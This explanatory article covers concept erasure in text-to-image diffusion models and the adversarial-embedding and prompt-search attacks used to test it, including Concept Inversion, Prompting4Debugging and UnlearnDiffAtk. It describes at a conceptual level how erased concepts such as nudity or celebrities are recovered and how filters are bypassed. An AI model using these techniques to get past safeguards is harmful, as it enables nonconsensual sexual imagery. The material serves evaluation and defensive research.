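# Adversarial Embeddings in Text-to-Image Safety: Testing Erased Models and Hardening Them

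## How a prompt becomes an image and where the safeguards act

A text-to-image model is a machine-learning system that generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL·E, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the internet, so they can produce nudity, violence and close imitations of living artists' work. Concept erasure, which many researchers call unlearning, changes a trained model, or the way it generates images, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept.

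The model first turns the words of the prompt into embeddings, which are vectors, or lists of numbers, that steer the drawing. An adversarial embedding is a vector found by optimisation that makes a model produce a concept its developers meant it to withhold. Since 2023 researchers have used such vectors to check whether erased models have really lost the concept, and several groups have then trained models against the vectors they found. Following a single prompt through the model helps show why a vector can work where the concept's own name fails.

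### From words to picture in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Suppose a user types "a village at night by Van Gogh" into Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 entries. The model stores a vector of 768 numbers, called a token embedding, for each entry and looks up the embeddings for the tokens in the prompt. At this stage, a token's embedding is the same regardless of the surrounding words.

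The text encoder reads the sequence of token embeddings and produces the text embedding, a new set of vectors that also reflects how the words combine. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The prompt affects the rest of the model only through the text embedding.

Robin Rombach and colleagues described the remaining half in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). To save computation, the model works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. Sampling starts from a latent of random noise. At each step, the denoising network (here a U-Net, a common type of image network) estimates the noise in the latent, and the sampler removes some of it. The text embedding enters the U-Net each time through cross-attention layers,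 which mix information from the prompt into each region of the image.

The denoising network acquires this skill by minimising a simple error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

During training, a program compresses a captioned image to a latent $z$, picks a random step $t$, and adds noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution to produce $z_t$. The higher $t$ is, the more noise it adds. A network with weights $\theta$ then predicts the noise from $z_t$, $t$ and the caption's text embedding $c$, and this prediction is written $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)$. The double bars with the small 2s give the squared distance between the true noise and the prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, steps and draws of noise.

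Developers usually want the picture to follow the prompt more closely than this training alone achieves. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans proposed what became the standard remedy in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They train one network to predict noise both with the condition $c$ and without it, using an empty input $\varnothing$ in its place. At sampling time the program runs the network both ways and combines the answers:

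$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies it. At $\alpha=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\alpha=1$ the sampler uses the ordinary conditional prediction, and values above 1 exaggerate the prompt's effect. For example, suppose one of the thousands of numbers in a prediction is 0.2 in the unconditional version and 0.5 in the conditional one. A scale of 7.5 then gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The technique spread quickly, and *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among its adopters.

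### Where developers can intervene

The earliest safeguard acts on the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered out explicit images and retrained the model, which took 150,000 hours of GPU time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to yield inappropriate pictures, often without naming anything explicit. A nudity detector flagged exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of about half. A developer who later discovers another unwanted concept has to retrain the model again.

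A prompt filter acts on the typed text before the model reads it. The simplest kind is a blocklist of words. Others use a classifier, or a language model that softens a risky request before passing it on. These filters don't change the image model, and they can only check requests that arrive as text.

A developer can steer denoising away from a concept during sampling, without altering the model's weights. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, reverses the direction of guidance so that the sampler moves away from unsafe content as it removes noise. Users of Stable Diffusion can do something similar with a negative prompt, which names what they do not want to see and also leaves the weights unchanged.

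Most concept erasure methods change the model's weights. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, group these methods by how they do so. Fine-tuning methods retrain part of the model in many small steps. Closed-form methods compute new weights in a single calculation, mostly for the matrices in the cross-attention layers, so that the embedding of the unwanted concept has the effect that a harmless embedding had before. (Kim and Qi also count Safe Latent Diffusion as erasure, classing it as intervention at inference time.) Developers also have to choose which part of the model to edit. They can reuse an edited text encoder in other image models that use CLIP, but an edit to the denoising network fits only that network.

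The image checker comes last, examining the finished picture and withholding it if it looks explicit. Stable Diffusion 1.4 shipped with one, but its documentation was so poor that Rando, Paleka and colleagues had to reverse-engineer it for *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). They found that it targets sexual content and ignores violence and gore. It is also very easy to switch off because the code is public. According to its title, a tutorial from August 2022 showed how to remove the filter in five seconds.

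### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a safeguard without such a switch. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), fine-tunes the denoising network and needs only the name of the concept, with no new images. It starts from a description of the model they would like to have:

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

$\theta^*$ are the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ are the new ones. $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model generates image $x$, $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. When an image clearly shows the concept, the denominator is large, so the image becomes less likely relative to other images.

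Stable Diffusion contains no classifier that could supply $P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)$. Bayes' rule gets around this by rewriting it as $P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)\,P_{\theta^*}(c)/P_{\theta^*}(x)$. Taking logarithms, and then the gradient with respect to $x$, removes $P_{\theta^*}(c)$, which does not depend on the image:

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(x)=\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)-\eta\left[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c)-\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

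In a diffusion model each of these gradients corresponds to a noise prediction, up to a factor that is the same in every term and therefore cancels. This gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\leftarrow\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right]$$

The arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right side, which is the guidance formula with a minus sign. With the earlier invented numbers and $\eta=1$, the target is 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The original network predicted 0.5 for the concept's name, and the erased one should predict −0.1. Guidance then enlarges the difference from the unconditional prediction. If that prediction stays at 0.2, a scale of 7.5 yields 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05. The original model gave 2.45, so the erased model moves as far away from the concept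 as the original moved towards it.

In each training step, the program uses the network being trained to produce a partly denoised latent from the concept's name. It runs the frozen network on that latent twice, with and without the name, and combines the two predictions into a target. It then adjusts the trained network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the target. *CRCE* (2025), which builds on ESD, describes this as self-distillation, since the targets come from a frozen copy of the same model. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps with one sample at a time, which takes far less computation than retraining on filtered data.

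ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and suits concepts that people ask for by name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers of the U-Net and suits nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed features of it from images in other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those images mostly unchanged. Researchers have since adapted ESD to newer designs, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

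On the I2P prompts, ESD-u at $\eta=1$ cut the number of flagged images from 796 to 134, well below the 417 of the retrained Stable Diffusion 2.0. Greater strength removed somewhat more nudity and did much more damage elsewhere. To measure the damage, Gandikota and colleagues had a classifier identify ordinary objects in the erased model's pictures:

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Fall in recognition of ordinary objects |
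|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Whole object classes were harder to remove cleanly. Across ten classes, erasure reduced the classifier's average accuracy on the erased class from 78.2% to 12.6%, but it also reduced accuracy on the other nine from 78.2% to 63.2%. Church was the hardest class to erase, with accuracy falling only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The model sometimes left out the crosses but still drew the building.

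Gandikota and colleagues used human raters instead of a classifier to test the erasure of artists' styles. Thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five genuine works. Genuine pictures averaged 3.85 and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. After erasure with ESD-x, the average was 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for negative prompts. The gap is wide, although the panel was small.

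Papers in this field report image quality alongside removal, because a method that ruined every image would also score well on removal. The FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures the statistical distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts, and higher is better. On 30,000 everyday captions, the original model had an FID of 14.50 and a CLIP score of 0.1592, while ESD-u at $\eta=1$ had 13.68 and 0.1585, so erasure did almost no harm by these measures.

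Both measures are crude, however. Real photographs scored 0.1561 on the CLIP measure, lower than every model in the comparison. FID also varies with the set-up. The published FID for the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion was 16.90, but Gandikota and colleagues measured 18.71, so a difference of a point or two between papers means little.

### Hosted services and open weights

The value of these safeguards depends on who runs the model. OpenAI and Google keep their current image generators on their own servers, so they can check both the customer's request and the resulting picture. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT have safeguards that block requests to undress people. Providers combine several such checks into pipelines that they update often and do not disclose.

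The usual measure of how well a system withstands attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for which an attack makes the forbidden concept appear, so lower is safer. The security company White Circle measured the rates for nudity in tests for *RISE* (2026) and a follow-up. According to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, they were 13.3% for DALL·E 3, 3.3% for GPT-Image-2, 7.8% for its successor GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, 9.5% for Google's Nano Banana 2 and 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1.

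When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can run it. Many people do so through Hugging Face, the dominant platform for sharing open models, which also hosts "Spaces", free demos that run a model in the browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), published by the nonprofit AI Forensics in July 2026, tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces by Hugging Face's default ranking. Each model received an AI-generated picture of a person and a single direct request to undress that person. Seven of the nine complied.

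These were image editors, which start from a picture as well as a text, and nobody attacked them. The result is evidence that safeguards were missing, but it doesn't show how well an erased model would resist attack. The code around the models added little protection. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model review the source code of those that produce images or video. It found that 3% checked the output and none checked the input. The few that did check mostly used Stable Diffusion's old image checker.

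There is also real demand for such pictures. Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that returned an error message instead of a picture, and collected 1,081 distinct requests in a week. A language model classified 73% of the requests as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample of its classifications by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. In August, AI Forensics followed up with a prototype that automatically identifies Spaces able to produce such images, which suggests that the platform could run a similar test itself.

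From 2 December 2026, the EU will ban AI systems designed to create sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems whose developers have not built in reasonable safeguards against creating such images. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Who can supply an embedding

A hosted service that accepts only text gives outsiders black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. Every request passes through the tokeniser, so the model receives only token embeddings from its own table. An attacker who has found a useful vector between the table's entries cannot type it, and must look for an adversarial prompt, which is ordinary text with the same effect.

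Someone who holds the weights has white-box access and can read every parameter and gradient. That person can skip the tokeniser and insert a vector directly, either as a token embedding in front of the text encoder or as a finished text embedding behind it. The gradients also make such vectors much easier to find, because they indicate how to change each number to bring the picture closer to a chosen target. The same access undoes most of the other safeguards:

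| Safeguard | Where it acts | What a person with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Before training | Train the model further on the missing images |
| Prompt filter | On the typed text | Leave it out, or bypass it with a vector |
| Guidance away from a concept | At each denoising step | Sample without it |
| Concept erasure by editing weights | Inside the network | Search for an embedding that still evokes the concept |
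| Image checker | On the finished picture | Delete it from the code |

Concept erasure is the only entry in the table that both works on an existing model and leaves no separate component to delete. Gandikota and colleagues therefore claimed that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The claim is fair for a user who tries to remove a filter, but the ESD target only specifies what the network should do for the text embedding of the concept's name. The original text encoder and its table of token embeddings also remain in place. Five months later, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) reported that a newly learned word embedding could bring erased concepts back.

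## Concept Inversion and the seven erasure methods it tested

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) developed the procedure behind that result, textual inversion, originally to personalise images. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, they wanted people to be able to ask a text-to-image model for their own cat or a childhood toy, which a written description rarely captures exactly. Textual inversion learns a single new token embedding from three to five photographs. The user can then use this new "word" in a prompt, for example to ask for an oil painting of that particular cat.

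In 2023, Minh Pham of New York University and four colleagues ran the same procedure on erased models, using pictures of the erased concept instead of the cat. They called the test Concept Inversion. Later papers often call it CCE, after the paper's title, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

### How textual inversion learns a word

Textual inversion adds a placeholder to the model's vocabulary and searches for a token embedding that makes it represent what a set of example photographs shows. The program puts the placeholder into a neutral sentence, such as "a photo of [placeholder]", and the text encoder turns the sentence into a text embedding. The program then adds noise to the latent of one of the photographs and has the denoising network predict that noise, guided by the text embedding. If the token embedding represents a grey cat but the photograph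 shows a ginger one, the prediction will be worse than it could be. The program uses the gradient of the error to adjust the token embedding, then repeats the process with other photographs, sentences and amounts of noise until the error has nearly stopped falling.

Written out, the learned vector is

$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c(y,v),t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

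Here $z$ is the latent of an example picture, $y$ is a neutral sentence, and $c(y,v)$ is the text embedding of that sentence with $v$ in place of the placeholder. The $\arg\min$ is the $v$ with the smallest average error. The error is the same as in ordinary training, but only $v$ changes while the weights $\theta$, the text encoder and every other vocabulary entry stay fixed.

A token embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 numbers, while the model that Gal and colleagues used had 1.4 billion parameters. They still found that one learned vector could capture a good deal about an object. They also asked crowd workers to describe objects well enough for an artist to recreate them, and gave the descriptions to the same model. The descriptions conveyed the most prominent features but lost finer details that the vector kept, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. The pictures generated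 with the vector were close variations on the object, not exact copies.

### From personalisation to a test of erasure

Pham and colleagues suspected that erasure methods looked successful because their developers had tested only the concept's name and a few related prompts. If a method had really removed the concept from the model, a search through all possible token embeddings should also fail to bring it back.

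The Concept Inversion tests assume that the tester has the erased model's weights and components, knows which erasure method the developer used, can find example pictures of the concept (through an image search, for instance) and has a fair amount of computing power. The tester may not change the weights, since anyone who can retrain the model could simply train it on pictures of the erased concept.

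The restriction is an odd one for an attacker, because a real person with the weights could ignore it. In the ICLR 2024 version of *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham and colleagues concede that the attack has limited practicality and defend it as a way to learn about the limits of erasure. Concept Inversion is therefore best read as a measurement of what the erased weights can still do.

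They applied it to seven methods, which to their knowledge were all those published for Stable Diffusion up to 19 September 2023. Five of them change the model's weights:

- Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) is Gandikota and colleagues' method of reversing the guidance for the concept's name.
- Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw a substitute when it receives the name, such as a clown or a middle-aged person for a celebrity. It penalises changes to weights that matter for other images and rehearses those images during training.
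- Forget-Me-Not fine-tunes the network so that the parts of a picture stop attending to the tokens of the concept's name.
- Ablating Concepts trains the network to treat the name as if it were a broader or similar concept, which its developers call an anchor.
- Unified Concept Editing is a closed-form edit of the cross-attention layers that limits the effect on a list of concepts to be kept.

The remaining two are negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, which only steer the sampling.

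Pham and colleagues mostly used the developers' own erased models where these had been released. Otherwise they made their own with the developers' public code. For Forget-Me-Not, they had to choose some training settings themselves, which they adjusted until the erasure appeared to work. This may explain some of the damage they later found in those models.

Ordinary textual inversion worked against the five methods that edit weights. It failed against negative prompts because the search did not account for the steering during sampling, so Pham and colleagues adapted it to learn a vector that also counteracted the steering. Safe Latent Diffusion required a further approximation because its correction at each step depends on earlier corrections, and tracking them all would have taken too much memory.

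### What came back

The test covered objects, celebrities, artists' styles and nudity, all with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For objects, Pham and colleagues used the ten classes that Gandikota and colleagues had used for ESD. They generated 500 pictures with the object's name in the prompt and another 500 with the learned vector in place of the name, then used an image classifier to identify what the pictures showed.

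The French horn shows how one result comes about. The original model's pictures of French horns were recognisable 99.3% of the time. After erasure with ESD, the classifier found no French horns at all in the pictures generated by name. With the learned vector, and exactly the same erased weights, it recognised 81.6%. The other classes under ESD varied a good deal:

| Class | Original model | ESD, by name | ESD, with learned vector |
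|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| Church | 79.6% | 0.8% | 87.4% |
| English springer | 93.6% | 0.2% | 48.2% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 0.0% | 81.6% |
| Garbage truck | 83.2% | 0.8% | 57.0% |
| Gas pump | 76.6% | 0.0% | 73.8% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 0.0% | 28.6% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| Tench (a fish) | 79.6% | 0.3% | 59.7% |
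| **Average** | **77.9%** | **0.2%** | **60.1%** |

The average of 60.1% is about three quarters of the original model's score. Parachutes and gas pumps returned almost completely, and churches became slightly more recognisable than before erasure. Golf balls mostly did not return. The cassette player's low score doesn't show that Concept Inversion failed, because the classifier hardly recognised it in the original model's pictures either.

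Before Concept Inversion, the erasure was also thorough. The classifier recognised a church in only 0.8% of the images generated from the class name, although Gandikota and colleagues had found this class the hardest to erase. Someone who tested only the class names would have had good reason to think these objects had been erased.

For celebrities, Pham and colleagues used Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie and a face detector released by the company GIPHY. The averages for each method were as follows:

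| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, learned vector | Celebrities, by name | Celebrities, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04% | 45.5% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Negative prompts | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
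| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |

Across the seven methods, recognition of objects rose from 9.89% to 57.94%. The published averages for celebrities are 8.15% and 67.13%, but the second figure is the mean of only four methods. The mean of all seven is 65.6%, which makes little difference to the conclusion. The main text of the conference version gives 13.68% and 68.8% for objects, but it covers only ESD, Unified Concept Editing, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, and leaves the other methods to an appendix.

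The averages also include two methods, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, that leave the model's weights unchanged, so the concept was certainly still in the model. The other five edit the weights, which makes them the real test of whether erasure removes anything. On those five, Concept Inversion raised recognition from 3.5% to 50.0% for objects and from 1.5% to 62.7% for celebrities.

Fifty people, each giving 96 responses, rated how closely images matched the artists' styles on the 1-to-5 scale that Gandikota and colleagues had used. Images that the erased models generated from the artist's name averaged 1.31, and those generated with a learned vector averaged 3.7. The images generated with a learned vector also scored higher than the original model's imitations, probably because the vector had been fitted to the artist's real works, while the original model was prompted with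 only the artist's name.

For nudity, Pham and colleagues put the learned vector in front of each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted the exposed body parts that a detector found. The erased models averaged 26.2 without the vector and 170.93 with it, while the original model had 99.75 without it. These figures appear to be averages over the detector's eight categories, which include feet, bellies and armpits, so they overstate how much of the recovered material was explicit. The higher count with the vector does not show that the erased models had become worse than the original, because the original was tested without any vector and most of the prompts do not mention nudity.

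### Where the test failed

Pham and colleagues overstated their results when they wrote that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented". Selective Amnesia still largely suppressed nudity under Concept Inversion, with the average count rising only from 2.5 to 5, compared with a rise from 12.5 to 252.63 for Ablating Concepts. Concept Inversion also failed almost entirely to recover three of the ten objects erased with Forget-Me-Not, reaching 0.2% for the chain saw and 0% for the church and the English springer.

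The Forget-Me-Not models that resisted the test also did badly on unrelated pictures, and Selective Amnesia's nudity model, which also resisted, lost quality on other concepts. Safe Latent Diffusion's settings involve the same trade-off. The learned vectors overcame the weak and medium settings and, in most cases, the strong one. The maximum setting resisted best, but it can completely change a picture's content.

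### The input-filtering hypothesis

Pham and colleagues concluded that erasure had given developers "a false sense of security". They argue that the methods act as a kind of input filter, though one inside the weights that nobody can delete separately. The erased model has learned to respond differently to the concept's name and to inputs close to it, but other inputs can still produce pictures of the concept.

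The conference version states this in terms of probability. Let $x$ be an image that shows the concept and $y$ an input. Erasure lowers $P_\theta(x\mid y)$, the probability of the image given that input, for certain values of $y$. To remove the concept entirely, a developer would have to lower $P_\theta(x)$, the probability of the image across all inputs. There are far too many inputs to calculate this in practice, so Pham and colleagues suggested adversarial training, which also lowers $P_\theta(x\mid y)$ for the inputs that an attack finds.

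The paper's main evidence for filtering is that vectors learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased also produced pictures in his style when put into the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the search had only exploited a quirk introduced by the erasure, the vectors should not have worked in the original model. The erasure seems to have missed routes to the style that already existed. The vectors also combined with other words about as well in the erased models as in the original, so a user could place the recovered concept in new scenes.

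The preprint interpreted this as erasure moving the concept to different inputs. The conference version claims, more cautiously, that erasure suppresses the concept when the prompt uses its name and that "some degree of input filtering is occurring". The later wording fits the evidence better, since a vector that works equally well before and after erasure doesn't suggest that the concept has moved.

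Four of the five researchers then examined how far the filter reaches in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024). They learned vectors for Van Gogh's style, forcing them to lie at different distances from the embedding of his name. In the original model, the style faded only when the vectors were very far from the name. In the ESD model, vectors close to the name no longer produced the style, but those further away did. This is what one would expect if ESD had blocked only a small region around the name.

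### Does the vector reveal the concept or teach it?

A serious objection to this is that the search uses pictures of the concept, so the learned vector might carry the concept into a model that had lost it. Gal and colleagues designed textual inversion for things the model had never seen, such as one person's mug. *Controllable Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) likewise describes it as a way to introduce a concept that the model did not originally contain. On this view, recovering a parachute from an erased model does not show that the model retained the concept.

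Pham and colleagues anticipated the problem and ran two controls. In one, they applied textual inversion to four film characters in the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images from the web, to see which characters were likely to be in the model's training data. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times, Gwen Stacy appeared rarely, and Spider-Man 2099 did not appear at all because his film came out after the dataset was compiled. Textual inversion reproduced Sonic and Miles Morales much better than the other two.

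For the other control, the researchers trained two small models from scratch on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros. Textual inversion produced worse zeros in the model trained without them. This is the better experiment because the researchers knew exactly what was in each model's training data, whereas the search of LAION-5B could have missed pictures.

Both controls support the paper's conclusion, but the evidence is limited. Pham and colleagues tested only four characters and one digit, and they present the results as sample pictures without a score. The pictures were worse for unfamiliar concepts but not complete failures, so Concept Inversion may well have taught the models something about those concepts.

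Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) take the opposing view in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They remark that textual inversion can represent objects that a model did not encounter during training, and offer this as an explanation of why their own method, AdvUnlearn, held up less well against learned vectors than against typed prompts. This explanation is convenient for them, and they do not test the claim in the paper with a model that never saw the concept. But Gal and colleagues' work supports the claim for individual objects.

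The two positions are easier to reconcile given the limits of what a vector can add. A learned vector of 768 numbers leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it can only select and combine things the network can already produce. A model trained on thousands of mugs, skulls and glazes can probably assemble a particular skull-shaped mug that was not in its training data. An unfamiliar digit is harder to assemble from nine others, as the control with the missing zeros suggests. How much a vector can "teach" should therefore depend on how similar the concept is to other things the model can draw.

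This affects the four categories differently. A church resembles many other buildings, so a model with no concept of a church might still draw one if given a good vector. The problem is worse for nudity, because a model that has learned a lot about people and bodies may be able to infer the rest. In their follow-up, Pham and colleagues make a related point about "model innocence", the aim of making a model behave as if it had never seen unsafe material. They argue that a sufficiently advanced innocent model could still produce such material, because it might understand both "safe for work" and negation.

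The objection hardly applies to another experiment in the same follow-up. It used a tiny digit model that takes eight numbers as its prompt, and a copy fine-tuned to draw one of the other nine digits whenever it was asked for a zero. The experiment tested every prompt on a regular grid with five possible values for each number, or 390,625 prompts in total. A classifier that checked the results for zeros found that some prompts made the fine-tuned model draw them with very high probability. Since these prompts came from the grid and were not fitted to pictures of zeros, they must have revealed an ability that the model still had.

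They also tested a copy edited without using any prompt. They trained a model to draw only zeros, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the copy's weights. This copy produced zeros much less readily across the same grid, so the search does not find zeros in every model, and the outcome depends on how the concept was erased. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on a concept's name can leave the concept intact elsewhere. It can't show how much of Stable Diffusion's 60.1% has the same cause, because a 768-dimensional space is too large to search with a grid.

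A positive result on Concept Inversion thus proves that the erased model can still produce recognisable pictures of the concept when given the right vector, which refutes the claim that it can no longer generate the concept. It does not prove that a memory of the concept survived the erasure, and the 60.1% figure does not measure how much of the concept remained. To measure that, researchers would need to run the same search on a model of the same size that had never seen the concept.

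The source of the ability matters less for the safety of a released model, because a person who can generate the forbidden pictures from a handful of examples has them either way. But someone with the weights could also retrain the model, so Concept Inversion adds little to what was already clear about that danger. It is more useful for checking an erasure method, because it can show that the method taught the model to avoid little more than a name.

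### The test since 2023

The percentages are dated because they describe a model from 2022 and erasure methods from the first nine months of 2023. Some later methods that train against learned vectors do far better. Researchers still use the test, however. *BARRIER* (2026), which proposes a new erasure method, reports results for CCE alongside two attacks that use typed prompts. According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a benchmark named M-ErasureBench also includes learned embeddings, and many methods that succeed on text prompts fail under its broader tests.

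*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares nine erasure methods under five attacks, none of which is Concept Inversion. Robustness scores from different papers can therefore come from quite different tests, and a method that does well against typed prompts may never have been tested against a learned vector.

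## Typed prompts found through the embedding space

Concept Inversion produces a vector that almost never matches an entry in the model's vocabulary, so someone who can only send text needs words with the same effect. Three papers from September and October 2023 described ways to find such words. Researchers still use all three methods as tests, for example in *EGLOCE* (2026), which proposes an addition to existing erasure methods.

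### Why words are harder to search

Words occupy isolated points in the embedding space, so a search among them can't take the tiny steps that textual inversion does. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "kitten", and the vocabulary entry nearest to a useful vector may mean something different. Trying every phrase is also impractical, since there are about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible phrases of four tokens. A search can instead use the continuous space for guidance and choose its candidates from the real vocabulary.

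*Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared searches restricted to words with searches of the continuous embedding space, using a model from which ESD had erased nudity. Two versions of the word-restricted search succeeded on 50.65% and 47.19% of the prompts, while their continuous counterparts succeeded on 13.32% and 27.68%. Every word is also a point in the continuous space, so the continuous searches must have missed vectors that would have worked. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the search may have been poor.

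### Comparing the erased model with the original

Prompting4Debugging suits a developer who has both the erased model and the original. It starts from a prompt that makes the original model draw the forbidden concept. It adds noise to the latent of that picture and gives the same noisy latent to both models, with the original prompt for the original model and a candidate prompt for the erased one. It then changes the candidate prompt to bring the two noise predictions as close together as possible, because models that predict the same noise should draw similar pictures.

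For the ESD test, Chin and colleagues began with 854 nudity prompts and kept the 361 for which Stable Diffusion produced nudity and ESD did not. At least one of the two versions of the search succeeded on 66.58% of them. In the controls, inserting random words into the prompts brought nudity back for 14.13%, and shuffling the words did so for 11.36%. Evidently, even an accidental change of wording could defeat some of ESD's protection.

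Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the sampling, at first looked more resistant. One version of the search succeeded on 25.67% of prompts against its maximum setting. The figure rose to 40.98% when Chin and colleagues switched the steering off during the search and back on for the final test. The steering had obstructed the search more than it had protected the model. Some defences for image classifiers similarly appear stronger than they are because they hide the gradients that an attack follows.

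### Using the erased model as a classifier

*To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for the original model with a test called UnlearnDiffAtk. The test relies on the finding in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) that a model trained only to generate images can also label them.

Take a picture with latent $z$ and a list of possible labels $c_1,\dots,c_n$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label:

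$$p(c_i\mid z)=\frac{p(c_i)\,p_\theta(z\mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p_\theta(z\mid c_j)}$$

If every label is equally likely beforehand, the terms $p(c_i)$ and $p(c_j)$ cancel. The best label is then the one under which the model is most likely to generate the picture. Nobody can calculate $p_\theta(z\mid c_i)$ exactly for a diffusion model, so Li and colleagues use a standard lower bound on its logarithm. After some simplification, this bound is a constant minus the average error in predicting the noise:

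$$\log p_\theta(z\mid c_i)\approx C-E_i,\qquad E_i=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_i,t)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Putting this into Bayes' rule removes the constant:

$$p(c_i\mid z)\approx\frac{e^{-E_i}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{E_i-E_j}}$$

The smaller $E_i$ is, the higher the probability, so the most likely label is the one with which the model best predicts the noise added to the picture. The last expression also depends only on the differences between errors. This helps a great deal in practice, because the errors vary widely with the noise. In an invented example, a photograph of a tench might give an error of 0.30 with the label "tench" and 0.32 with "church" under one draw of noise, and 0.51 and 0.53 under another. The error for "tench" is 0.02 lower both times. Li and colleagues therefore test every label with the same noise.

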